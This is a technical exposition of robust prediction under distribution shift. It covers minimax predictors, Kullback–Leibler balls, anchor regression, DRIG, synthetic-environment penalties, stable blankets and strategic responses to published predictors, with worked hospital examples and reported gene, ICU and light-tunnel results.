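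At $m = 0.3$, the 0.9/0.1 predictor and the constant both have a worst-case risk of 0.25. The mark is still useful, though comparing only these two predictors would not show it. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 lower the worst-case risk to 0.21, but they raise the risk at the training hospital from 0.09 to 0.13.

### Balls around the training distribution

Capping the flip rate requires knowing that the marking policy is what varies. Distributionally robust optimization is often used without knowing what varies. It then considers all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution, a set called a ball of radius $\rho$.

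One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible record, take the logarithm of its probability at the new hospital divided by its probability at the training hospital, then average over records from the new hospital. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A hospital with flip rate $\varepsilon$ lies at a divergence of

$$D(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{0.1} + (1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{0.9}$$

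from the training hospital. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ this is about 0.154 nats, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it is about 0.511. So the minimax predictor drops the mark once the radius reaches 0.511 nats. This is a large shift by statistical standards. Ten labelled records from the coin-toss hospital would typically favour its own flip rate over the training rate by a factor of about 165.

The ball also contains distributions outside the flip-rate family, such as hospitals where most patients are ill, but they do not change the threshold. The risk of the $1/2 \pm t$ predictor depends only on the flip rate. If the highest flip rate the ball allows within the family is $m$, no other distribution in the ball exceeds it, because recording only whether each mark is right or wrong discards information, which cannot increase the divergence.

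The threshold depends on how accurate the mark was in training. With a training flip rate of 0.02, the threshold is 1.27 nats, and with 0.3 it is only 0.09 nats. The divergence is not symmetric, so the threshold also depends on which hospital's records are averaged over. Averaging over records from the training hospital instead gives 0.368 nats.

A more serious difficulty arises when the records contain other fields, such as the brand of the X-ray machine, which has nothing to do with the illness or the mark. If 99% of training records show brand A and 99% of records at a new hospital show brand B, the new hospital is 4.5 nats from the training distribution, even though the mark works there exactly as before. A ball large enough to contain this hospital also contains the coin-toss hospital, so its minimax predictor ignores the mark. A cap on the flip rate can let the brand vary freely while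 the predictor still uses the mark.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) make the same objection in general terms in *Causality-oriented robustness*. If environments differ mainly in one direction, a ball large enough to include the distant ones also includes many distributions that differ in other directions, so the resulting predictions are too conservative, especially with many variables. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that reducing the radius does not solve the problem, because a smaller ball may leave out relevant shifts. Even the ball of 0.154 nats, which allows flip rates only up to 0.3, includes a hospital where about 77% of patients are ill.

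### Additive shifts to a numerical feature

With a numerical feature, what the adversary knows matters as much as how far the feature can move. Let the target $Y$ and the measurement noise $N$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the downstream feature be

$$X = Y + N + v,$$

where $v$ is a shift that the adversary chooses subject to $\mathbb{E}[v^2] \leq \gamma$. It could be a miscalibrated instrument or extra noise. The predictor is $bX$, with error $(1-b)Y - bN - bv$.

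If $v$ must be independent of $Y$ and $N$, the worst-case risk is

$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2,$$

and the best coefficient is $b = 1/(2+\gamma)$. The coefficient shrinks as the permitted shift grows but is never zero for a finite $\gamma$. Extra noise can bury the signal, but some of it always remains.

The term $\gamma b^2$ is the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients to prevent overfitting. A ridge penalty is known to be optimal when independent measurement errors of bounded size may contaminate the features, and *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) uses this equivalence to introduce its method.

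If $v$ can depend on $Y$ but not on $N$, the most damaging choice is $v = -\sqrt{\gamma}\,Y$, which cancels part of the signal. For $\gamma < 1$, the remaining signal has strength $s = 1 - \sqrt{\gamma}$, and the minimax coefficient is $s/(1+s^2)$. At $\gamma = 1$, the adversary can set $v = -Y$, so $X = N$ carries no information about the target and the coefficient is zero.

| Limit on $\mathbb{E}[v^2]$ | Coefficient, $v$ independent | Worst-case risk | Coefficient, $v$ may depend on $Y$ | Worst-case risk |
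|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

A Kullback–Leibler ball cannot separate these two kinds of shift. If $N$ is normally distributed, adding 1 to everybody's reading and setting $v = -Y$ each put the new environment at a divergence of 0.5 nats from training, so any ball that contains one contains the other. The first change is harmless to anyone who recalibrates the instrument, but the second destroys the feature.

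### Learning the directions of shift from data

The examples so far assumed that we know the causal graph and where shifts enter it. Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler and colleagues) estimates the directions of the shifts from training data. It needs an *anchor* $A$, an observed variable, such as the hospital or the year, that influences the system but is not influenced by it. The anchor is needed only during training.

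For coefficients $b$, let the residual be $Y - X^\top b$. Write $P_A$ for the part of a variable that a linear function of the anchor explains, so that with hospitals as anchors $P_A$ gives each hospital's average. With all variables centred at zero, anchor regression minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

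The first term measures how much the residual varies within hospitals. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, measures how much the average residual differs between hospitals.

Three familiar methods are special cases:

- At $\gamma = 0$ the method is *partialling out*, which subtracts each hospital's averages and fits a regression to what is left.
- At $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares.
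- As $\gamma \to \infty$ it approaches two-stage least squares, the *instrumental variables* method, which estimates causal effects using only the variation that the anchor explains.

The guarantee holds for a linear structural model in which features, target and hidden variables $H$ satisfy

$$W = BW + \varepsilon + MA, \qquad W = (X, Y, H).$$

The matrix $B$ contains the causal effects among the variables, $M$ the effects of the anchor, and $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of the anchor. A new environment replaces $MA$ by a shift $v$. The class contains every shift that satisfies

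$$vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\, M^\top.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds in every direction, so for any vector $w$, the squared shift $(w^\top v)^2$ is at most $\gamma$ times its average value in training. Roughly, future shifts may be up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as typical training shifts, in directions where the anchor has already moved the system.

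The anchor objective is exactly the worst-case risk over this class. Because the model is linear, the residual equals $w^\top(\varepsilon + MA)$ for some vector $w$ that depends on $b$. In a shifted environment it is $w^\top(\varepsilon + v)$. The shift is independent of the noise, which has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes and the risk is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(w^\top v)^2]$, where the expectation in the last term is unnecessary if $v$ is fixed. The bound on $v$ limits the last term to $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top MA)^2]$, and some shift in the class attains this limit. The worst-case risk is therefore $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top MA)^2]$, which is the anchor objective.

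In the downstream example, let $X = Y + N + A$, where $A$ is $+1$ at half of the hospitals and $-1$ at the others. Anchor regression then gives $b = 1/(2+\gamma)$, the same coefficient found above for independent shifts. As $\gamma$ grows, $b$ approaches zero, which is the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$. This fits the general result, which Bühlmann describes for linear models, that the causal coefficients are minimax when interventions can be arbitrarily strong but act only on the features.

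Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the intermediate range with a feature that does cause the target. A hidden variable $H$ affects both:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

with $A = \pm 1$ and all noise terms of variance 1. The anchor coefficient works out to $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. It falls from 2 under partialling out, through 1.67 under least squares, to the causal value of 1. If a new environment replaces $A$ by a constant shift of 1.8, the mean squared errors are 6.24, 4.66 and 5 respectively. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ has an error of 4.28. The causal coefficient has an error of 5 under every shift of $X$, however large, and only overtakes anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ once the shift exceeds about 3.5.

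### Shifts that change the variance

Anchor regression penalizes only differences in averages. Suppose that $X = Y + N$ at one hospital and $X = Y + N + D$ at another of equal size, where $D$ is additional noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The average residual is zero at both hospitals for every $b$, so the anchor penalty is zero. The coefficient therefore stays at its pooled least-squares value of 0.4 for any $\gamma$.

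Shen and colleagues designed DRIG, short for Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients, to use such differences. DRIG requires a *reference environment*, labelled 0, whose noise has the smallest second moments. Its objective for a linear predictor is

$$R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big),$$

where $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$ and the weights $\omega_e$ add up to 1. This is the reference risk plus $\gamma$ times the average excess risk elsewhere. At $\gamma = 0$ it is least squares on the reference environment, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is least squares on the pooled data. With the two hospitals above, the coefficient is $2/(4+\gamma)$, which is 0.22 at $\gamma = 5$ and tends to zero.

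The guarantee again assumes a linear model whose causal coefficients are the same everywhere. Let $S_e$ be the matrix of second moments of the noise in environment $e$. The DRIG objective equals the worst-case risk over all environments whose noise $v$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq S_0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e (S_e - S_0).$$

Here $v$ is the entire noise of the new environment, including the target's own noise, and its components may depend on one another. If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG and anchor regression coincide. Otherwise DRIG can protect against shifts in more directions. With two environments, anchor regression protects against at most a two-dimensional set of shifts, while DRIG protects against shifts in every direction if the second environment adds noise to every variable.

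Despite the dependence, the bound excludes the destructive shift $v = -Y$ from the earlier example for every value of $\gamma$. In the two-hospital example, this shift would turn the noise of $X$ into $N - Y$. The combination $Y - k(N - Y)$ would then have second moment $1 + 2k + 2k^2$, which exceeds the bound of $1 + k^2(1 + \gamma/2)$ for small enough positive $k$. An adversary who leaves the target's variance unchanged therefore cannot correlate the noise of $X$ with the target, and the coefficient reaches zero only in the limit $\gamma \to \infty$.

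A larger $\gamma$ can also increase reliance on a downstream feature. Suppose instead that the two hospitals differ only in the variance of $Y$, with $X = Y + N$ at both. The excess risk is then proportional to $(1-b)^2$, so $b$ rises towards 1 as $\gamma$ grows. This happens because $X$ is the predictor's only source of information about a target that may vary much more than before.

### Bounds without a causal model

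Berarducci and colleagues drop the linear causal model and bound the second moments of the observed data directly. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the matrices of second moments of $(X, Y)$ in the two training environments. The class contains every distribution whose own matrix $M$ satisfies

$$M \preceq \tfrac12 (M_1 + M_2) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} M_\Delta^+.$$

The matrix $M_\Delta^+$ measures how the two environments differ. It is built from the difference between the features' second moments by replacing negative eigenvalues with their absolute values, so neither environment has to be less noisy than the other. The worst-case formula needs no causal assumption, because the squared error of a linear predictor depends on the data only through second moments.

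Without causal assumptions, however, the coefficients need not approach the causal ones as $\gamma$ grows. In one simulation, the graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, a hidden variable affects both $X_1$ and $Y$, and the second environment shifts $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$. The causal coefficients are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, but the limiting coefficients are 0.44 and −0.92, so the robust predictor relies mainly on the downstream feature $X_2$.

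The paper gives conditions under which the limit is causal. The average of $Y$ given its causes must be the same linear function in every environment. The average product of each feature and the causal predictor's error must also be the same in every environment. The environments must differ enough in all feature directions to determine a unique solution. The simulation violates these conditions because the target itself shifts.

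### Robustness from a single environment

All these methods need at least two environments or an anchor. Yang and colleagues study the case of a single environment. They assume the target is $Y = g_0(X) + \varepsilon$, where $g_0$ is the causal prediction function and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $g_0(X)$. Under this assumption, the errors of $g_0$ are equally large, on average, among cases with low predictions and cases with high ones. A predictor that relies on a downstream feature often lacks this property.

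The method checks the property by creating *synthetic environments*. Each consists of all training cases with $g(X) \leq s$, where $g$ is a candidate predictor and $s$ is a threshold. The method compares the error in each environment with the overall error, squares the weighted difference, and averages over thresholds to get a penalty $\mathcal{T}(g)$. This penalty is zero exactly when the average squared error is the same at every level of the prediction. Training then minimizes the ordinary risk plus $\lambda \mathcal{T}(g)$.

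This objective also equals a worst-case risk, where an adversary can reweight cases according to their predicted values, subject to a penalty that falls as $\lambda$ rises. For large $\lambda$, the formula allows some negative weights, which no real population has, so the objective is an upper bound on the worst case over nonnegative weights.

Reweighting by the prediction never changes the distribution of $Y$ given $X$, but a new marking policy does. The guarantee at a finite $\lambda$ therefore does not cover the shifts that cause collapse. The method protects against those shifts only if a large penalty leads it to $g_0$. For that, Yang and colleagues must also assume that no predictor with a constant error level is correlated with the target's noise. They acknowledge that this assumption generally cannot be tested with data from one distribution.

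When features and target are jointly normal, the assumption fails if the least-squares predictor differs from the causal one. In the downstream example, where $X = Y + N$ with normal $Y$ and $N$, the least-squares predictor is $X/2$. Its error $(Y - N)/2$ is independent of $X$, so the penalty is zero and the coefficient stays at 1/2 for every $\lambda$.

The method can work very well with other distributions. In one simulation, the target is twice its cause plus noise with two separate peaks, and a second feature is half the target plus similar noise. Least squares uses both features, and its mean squared error rises from 2.86 on data like the training data to between 8.93 and 13.86 under three changes to the mechanism that generates the second feature. With a very large penalty, the method comes close to using the cause alone, and its error is about 4.0 in all four settings.

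### Results on gene and hospital data

Shen, Berarducci, Yang and their co-authors all used the same large set of experiments on human retinal cells, in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time. Each suppressed gene defines an environment, and the task is to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others.

Shen and colleagues trained on 11,485 untreated cells and ten sets of treated ones. They tested on 50 environments in which biologists had suppressed a gene other than the ten targeted in training. DRIG's worst-case error fell as $\gamma$ increased and changed little beyond $\gamma = 5$. Anchor regression also improved on least squares, but by less.

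Yang and colleagues followed the same design and varied the number of treated training environments. With one treated environment, the average worst-case error was 1.113 for pooled least squares, 0.993 for DRIG and 0.731 for their penalty computed within each environment. With all ten treated, the errors were 0.821, 0.688 and 0.729, and combining DRIG with the penalty gave 0.677. These numbers understate the error of every tuned method, because the tuning values were chosen for their performance on the test environments.

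Berarducci and colleagues found that least squares, with the full training sample, had a lower error than causal regularization in 75.3% of 417 test environments, though mostly by a small margin. With only 100 cells from each of the two training environments, least squares had the lower error in 22.8%.

The choice of test environments explains at least part of the contrast. The 50 environments in the other two papers were the ones where least squares, fitted to untreated cells, had done worst. They are a reasonable test of worst-case performance, but are little help in judging how much accuracy a robust predictor gives up in an ordinary environment. The 417 environments include many that resemble the training data, where the shift does little harm to least squares.

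Shen and colleagues also predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients. They trained on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and tested on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than pooled least squares, but anchor regression did not. The data violated DRIG's assumption of a quietest reference environment, so its guarantee did not strictly apply. The test set was also small and came from a single hospital.

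### Who chooses the radius

Each of these guarantees assumes a limit on the size of the shift. The obvious objection is that the limit is arbitrary. A maximum flip rate of 0.3 gives a forecast of 0.7 for marked patients, and a maximum of 0.4 gives 0.6, but records from the training hospital alone are not enough to choose between them.

Methods based on interventions leave the user with fewer choices, but the size of the shift is still one of them. A distance ball requires both a measure of distance and a radius. Anchor regression and DRIG take the directions and relative sizes of the shifts from the training environments, but the user must still set $\gamma$. Shen and colleagues say that without data from the new environment, this requires expert knowledge, as with the radius of a ball. Yang and colleagues also have no rule for choosing $\lambda$ from data.

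Everyone has to make this choice, which partly answers the objection. Pooled least squares is the minimax predictor for $\gamma = 1$ in both anchor regression and DRIG, so anyone who uses it for its worst-case performance has accepted that limit. Allowing every flip rate is also a choice, $m = 1$, and it leads to the constant predictor.

The limit also need not be exact. In the running example, the predictor designed for a maximum flip rate of $m$ beats the constant until the actual flip rate passes the midpoint between $m$ and 1/2. With $m = 0.3$ that midpoint is 0.4, so even a hospital with a flip rate of 0.38 does better using the mark than ignoring it. The stable results beyond $\gamma = 5$ in the gene data also suggest that the limit can be approximate, although Shen and colleagues found that the choice of $\gamma$ can still matter a good deal for particular interventions.

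With many training environments, one can estimate a suitable $\gamma$ by holding some of them out. Rothenhäusler and colleagues did this with 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, which they predicted from the weather, using the date as the anchor. They fitted the model on some days and measured its errors on others. The 90th percentile of the daily errors was lowest at $\gamma \approx 2$, where it was about 10% lower than with least squares. The procedure assumes that future days will differ from past days much as past days differed from each other.

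Berarducci and colleagues use cross-validation to select the $\gamma$ with the smallest penalty on held-out data from the same two environments. With unlimited data, the penalty would keep falling as $\gamma$ grew, and in two of the simulations the procedure did select the largest value available. In smaller samples it selects smaller values, because the limiting solution is hard to estimate. The chosen value therefore reflects the precision of the estimates more than the size of any future shift. In a physical test system with 1,378 pairs of environments, cross-validation selected $\gamma = 0$, which is plain least squares, for 521 pairs.

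Data from the new environment are more informative. Shen and colleagues propose a variant, DRIG-A, that sets $\gamma$ and the weights so that the second moments implied by the model match those observed in the new environment. This can work even without labels. In the example with $X = Y + N + v$ and an independent shift, the second moment of $X$ is $2 + \mathbb{E}[v^2]$, so unlabelled readings are enough to estimate the size of the shift. Unlabelled records don't help in the hospital example, because half of them carry a mark at every flip rate from 0 to 1. Identifying the kind of hospital requires checking some of the marks against diagnoses.

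## Fixing the target's mechanism: causal parents and stable blankets

Training data seldom show how large future shifts may be. Another kind of limit allows shifts of any size but restricts which mechanisms can change. The way hospital staff mark records and the number of exposed patients may change freely, but exposure to the infection must cause illness at the same rate as in training. Bühlmann states this restriction as two conditions: an environment does not act directly on the target, and it does not change the mechanism that produces the target from its causes.

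### The collapse argument at each value of the causes

Suppose the record now includes exposure $C$. Half the training patients are exposed. 75% of the exposed patients and 25% of the unexposed are ill, so half of all patients are ill, as before. The mark $X$ still has a flip rate of 0.1 in both groups.

Consider only the exposed patients at the coin-toss hospital. Three quarters of them are ill whatever their records show, so no forecast does better than 0.75, which has a risk of $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. For the unexposed, the best forecast is 0.25, with the same risk. Under squared loss, the collapse formula becomes

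$$R_{e_0}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid C)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{e_0}\big[(f(C,X) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid C])^2\big] \;\geq\; 0.1875.$$

The predictor $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C]$ has a risk of 0.1875 at every hospital, so it is minimax. The collapse is only partial, because the predictor still uses the exposure after dropping the mark, and the worst-case risk falls from 0.25 to 0.1875.

At the training hospital, the predictor with this guarantee has a higher risk than the best predictor that uses both features, which has a risk of 0.080. The risk of that two-feature predictor rises to 0.34 at the coin-toss hospital and 0.65 where staff reverse the marks.

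The adversary may also change how many patients are exposed. At a hospital where everyone is exposed, 75% of patients are ill. The exposure-based predictor assigns each of them a probability of 0.75, and its risk is still 0.1875. When the adversary controlled the frequency of illness directly, the minimax forecast moved towards 1/2. Here the forecast does not move, because the adversary can change that frequency only through exposure, which is recorded.

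The general proof uses the companion environments of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, in which $X$ has no information about $Y$ beyond what is in $C$. If the class contains a companion for every environment, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C]$.

Other predictors may tie with the causal predictor. Suppose 90% of the exposed and 40% of the unexposed fall ill. The causal predictor's squared-error risk is then 0.09 for the exposed and 0.24 for the unexposed, so its worst hospital is one with no exposed patients. A predictor that predicts 0.6 for the exposed instead of 0.9 has a risk of 0.18 in that group, but its worst-case risk is still 0.24, so it is also minimax. It is nevertheless worse wherever there are exposed patients and the mark is uninformative. Kühne and colleagues point out that such differences in risk between groups disappear if the target is a function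 of its causes plus independent noise. The causal predictor's squared-error risk then equals the noise variance in every environment.

### Invariant feature sets

A feature set $Z$ is *invariant* if the distribution of $Y$ given $Z$ is the same in every environment of the class. The causal parents of $Y$ are invariant whenever Bühlmann's two conditions hold, because the mechanism of $Y$ and its noise determine the distribution of $Y$ given its parents, and neither changes.

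Let $Z$ be any invariant feature set, and let $\mathcal{Q}_Z$ be the class of all joint distributions of features and target in which $Y$ given $Z$ has its training distribution. The distributions must also have densities with respect to a common product measure, which rules out setting a continuous feature to one exact value. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that the mean of $Y$ given $Z$ minimizes the worst-case expected squared loss over $\mathcal{Q}_Z$. Kühne and colleagues extend this minimax theorem to every loss for which the true mean is the unique best prediction.

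The theorem assumes less than *covariate shift*, a standard assumption under which the full set of features is invariant. It requires only some subset to be invariant, but that subset must be invariant at the new hospital as well as in training. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that one cannot test this with training data. They believe that nobody can prove anything useful about an unseen environment without an assumption of this type.

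Because the class $\mathcal{Q}_Z$ depends on $Z$, the theorem does not help to choose between invariant sets. If every hospital has the same share of exposed patients, $\{C\}$ is invariant, but so is the empty set. For the empty set, the class contains every hospital where half the patients are ill, including hospitals where exposure is unrelated to illness. The minimax predictor over that class is the constant 1/2, with a risk of 0.25. For $\{C\}$, the link between exposure and illness is fixed, and the risk is 0.1875. Both results are correct, but the constant predictor guards against a change that the fixed mechanism of $Y$ rules out. Kühne and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms and therefore start from the interventions that can happen, so that the class is the same for every candidate set.

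### Hidden common causes

So far the recorded causes have been the only link between the target and anything upstream of it. Christiansen and colleagues allow a hidden variable $H$ that affects both the features and the target. Write $V$ for all the features together. Their model of the target is

$$Y = g_0(V) + \xi,$$

where $g_0$ is the causal function and $\xi$ has mean zero and may depend on $H$. The model also covers many problems with downstream features. Such a feature is correlated with the target's own noise, so one can treat that noise as part of $H$. In the hospital example with a numerical target, $g_0$ would depend on exposure but not on the mark.

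For any predictor $f$ and any intervention $i$ on the features, the risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(g_0(V) - f(V))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\xi^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\xi\,(g_0(V) - f(V))\big].$$

The causal function $g_0$ has risk $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$ in every environment. Another predictor can beat it only if the last term is negative, which requires the features to help predict the hidden part of the target. An intervention is *confounding-removing* if it makes the features independent of $H$. Under such an intervention the last term is zero, so no predictor has risk below $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$. If the class contains at least one such intervention, $g_0$ is therefore minimax. If, in addition, no feature causes the target, $g_0$ is constant and the minimax predictor collapses fully.

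For linear predictors, the class of interventions does not need to include one that removes confounding if the features can vary without limit. An error in a coefficient multiplies the feature, so the resulting loss grows with the feature's size. The precise condition is that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}_i[VV^\top]$ has no upper bound over the class of interventions, so the adversary can make the features vary as much as it likes in all directions at once. The causal function is then the only minimax predictor among linear functions. The set of all additive shifts meets this condition, although no single shift breaks the dependence on $H$.

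If neither condition holds, a different predictor may have a lower worst-case risk than $g_0$, but Christiansen and colleagues show that it cannot be far away. Suppose the worst-case risk of $f$ is no higher than that of $g_0$. In every environment, the root-mean-square distance from $Y$ to $g_0(V)$ is the standard deviation of $\xi$, and the distance from $Y$ to $f(V)$ is at most that. By the triangle inequality, $f$ and $g_0$ are at most two standard deviations apart, so

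$$\sup_i \; \mathbb{E}_i\big[(g_0(V) - f(V))^2\big] \;\leq\; 4\,\text{Var}(\xi).$$

The bound can be very loose. In the anchor regression example with a hidden variable, $\text{Var}(\xi) = 5$, so the bound is 20, but the squared distance between the $\gamma = 5$ predictor and the causal function is at most 0.57 over the shifts the predictor was designed for.

The causal function is also the safer choice when the class of interventions is uncertain. A minimax predictor designed for one set of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal function's over any subset of that set, but it can do worse than the causal function outside the set. Christiansen and colleagues therefore think that one can improve on the causal function only with reason to believe that the real interventions do not go far beyond the specified ones.

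### Children that no intervention reaches

The causal parents are often not the best invariant set. Suppose the record also contains a blood test $S$, which gives the wrong result for 20% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. An outside laboratory runs the test, and hospitals cannot change how it does so. Like the mark, $S$ is an effect of the illness, but the adversary cannot alter it.

An exposed patient with a positive test is ill with probability

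$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.8}{0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2} \approx 0.923,$$

and an exposed patient with a negative test with probability 0.429. For unexposed patients the figures are 0.571 and 0.077. The risk is about 0.132 at every hospital, against 0.1875 for exposure alone. The table compares predictors that are each optimal at the training hospital for the features they use.

| Features used | Risk at the training hospital | Risk with coin-toss marks | Risk with reversed marks |
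|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exposure | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Exposure and blood test | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Exposure and mark | 0.080 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Exposure, blood test and mark | 0.062 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The *stable blanket*, which Niklas Pfister and co-workers introduced in 2021, extends this idea to larger graphs. Kühne and colleagues construct it by discarding any children of the target that interventions can alter, along with everything downstream of those children. The stable blanket then consists of the target's parents, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children.

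Those other parents are needed to keep the set invariant. Suppose the blood test's error rate depends on the brand of the machine, and hospitals may change brands. A positive result then means different things at different hospitals, so exposure and the test alone are no longer an invariant set. Adding the brand makes the set invariant again, because the test's error rate for a given brand never changes.

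If no intervention acts on any child, the stable blanket is the *Markov blanket*, which contains the parents, the children and the children's other parents. The Markov blanket gives the best predictions in any single environment, but it may include children whose mechanisms change in another environment.

Kühne and colleagues prove that, among predictors that don't use the discarded features, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every environment, and therefore the lowest worst-case risk. Given the blanket, the other permitted features add no information about the target in any environment. In particular, the stable-blanket predictor never has higher risk than the predictor based on the causal parents in the same environment.

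Kühne and colleagues show that using the discarded features cannot lower the worst-case risk if every environment has a companion in the class that meets two conditions. The companion must have the same distribution of the blanket features, and in it the discarded features must add nothing to what the blanket features reveal about the target. The proof is the companion argument from above.

They also give a condition that is easier to check. For each environment, the class must contain a version in which independent noise replaces every alterable child of the target and the other mechanisms stay the same. No unalterable child may also be downstream of an alterable one. Their example is a health outcome measured by several sensors and questionnaires, where tampering with one measurement does not affect the others. The hospital example also meets the condition, because staff can mark by coin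 toss and the blood test does not depend on the mark.

A cap on the flip rate below 1/2 would violate both conditions, because the mark would then be informative in every environment. The graph condition also matters, because when it fails, a predictor outside the stable blanket can have lower worst-case risk. This happens in van Ommen's cancer example, where pain depends on aspirin use.

### When people respond to the predictor

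A published predictor can itself cause the shift. Kühne and colleagues study this in a *prediction-intervention game*. A *leader* chooses a predictor, and a *follower* examines it and then picks an intervention that serves its own goal. The leader's risk is the predictor's risk in the resulting environment. The follower can represent many individuals who each adjust their own features, because together they affect the leader in the same way as one follower who sets the mechanisms for the whole population.

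Credit scoring in the United States provides a real example. Companies charged $1,000 to $2,000 to add an applicant, in name only, to a stranger's well-kept credit card account. The good history then appeared in the applicant's record, but the applicant was no more likely to repay a loan. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moved 28% of "subprime" and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers into a better credit category. The score developer FICO announced in 2007 that it would ignore these shared accounts, but gave them less weight instead after warnings that ignoring them might break an equal-credit rule. Ignoring them would have left overall accuracy statistically unchanged, but would have significantly reduced it for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own.

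With a predictor based on causal parents, a driver in the car insurance example can no longer lower the premium by choosing a different car colour, but can still lower it by installing safety features, which also reduces the chance of an accident.

Because the follower reacts to the predictor, a lower risk in every fixed environment does not guarantee a lower risk in the game. The follower might respond to the better predictor by moving to a worse environment. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket still does at least as well as the parents against two kinds of follower:

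- a follower who wants to maximize the leader's risk;
- a follower who wants a high (or low) average prediction, minus a cost that depends on the intervention but not on the predictor.

The result for the adversarial follower is immediate, since the game is then ordinary worst-case risk minimization. For the follower who cares about the average prediction, invariance implies that the average prediction from either set equals the average of $Y$ in every environment. The follower therefore chooses the same environment under both predictors, and the stable blanket's risk there is lower or equal.

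If the follower has a different goal, the parent-based predictor can have lower risk than the stable-blanket predictor. In the paper's example, the follower can switch a cause on or off, and the target is 1 with probability 1/3 when the cause is on and 1/2 when it is off. A child of the target, which the follower cannot alter, reveals the target's value only when the cause is on. The follower wants to make the average squared prediction small. Against the parent-based predictor, it switches the cause on, and the leader's risk is 2/9. The stable-blanket predictor would make no errors with the cause on, but its predictions of 0 and 1 would have a larger average square than the constant prediction of 1/2 it makes with the cause off. The follower therefore leaves the cause off, and the leader's risk is 1/4.

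A leader also needs to know the stable blanket before followers respond. Followers may base their actions on information that nobody used in training, which adds arrows to the causal graph. The blanket stays the same if this information excludes the target and the discarded features. But if staff began choosing the brand of blood-testing machine based on the mark, the test would lie downstream of the mark, and the blanket computed from the training graph would no longer be invariant.

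### Simulations and a light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues simulated the game with five features. $X_1$ and $X_2$ cause the target, $X_3$ and $X_4$ are its children, and $X_5$ is a child of $X_4$. The follower can shift $X_1$ and $X_4$ by at most $b$. The follower is a neural network trained either to maximize the leader's mean squared error or to minimize the average prediction.

In the linear version, the published equations determine the risks exactly. Predicting from the parents gives a mean squared error of 0.16 for every $b$, and predicting from the stable blanket $\{X_1, X_2, X_3\}$ gives about 0.083. Using all five features lowers the error to 0.016 if nobody intervenes. But a constant shift of $X_4$ by 1 raises it to about 0.35, and a follower who adapts the shift to each case can raise it further. In the simulations, the error curves were also flat for the parents and the stable blanket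 and rose steeply for the full set.

In the nonlinear version, which used neural networks trained on 50,000 cases, the curves for the two invariant sets rose slightly. For the parents, the whole increase between $b = 0.25$ and $b = 1$ was estimation error, because the follower moved cases to regions where the fitted function was inaccurate. For the stable blanket, about 80% of the increase was real. The follower lowered $X_1$ for most cases, which moved the target to values where $X_3$ is less informative about it. An invariant feature set fixes the best prediction for each combination of feature values, but the adversary can still choose the combinations for which the target is hardest to predict.

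The team ran a physical test in a computer-controlled light tunnel with an adjustable lamp and pairs of infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The target was whether the first infrared sensor read above 12,500. The features were the lamp's three colour settings and the readings at positions two and three. After measuring the target, the experimenters used its value to set an extra infrared light and a polarizing filter that affect only position three. The two readings at position three were therefore effects of the target that the experimenters could alter.

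The leader trained on three environments with 10,000 observations each. The follower aimed for the lowest average prediction and could choose among up to 24 environments, starting with those closest to a reference setting. The follower's choice substantially affected only the predictor that used all the features, which also had the highest error when the follower had many options. Predictions from the colour settings alone were stable but less accurate than those from the colours and the sensors at position two. A method that searched the training data for invariant and predictive sets, without using the causal graph, selected this larger set and had the lowest error whenever the follower had at least five environments to choose from.

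The team prepared 49 environments and reported tests on only the nearest 24. These include mild reversals of the training pattern, but the strongest reversals are among the other 25. The result for the full feature set therefore probably understates how badly it could perform.

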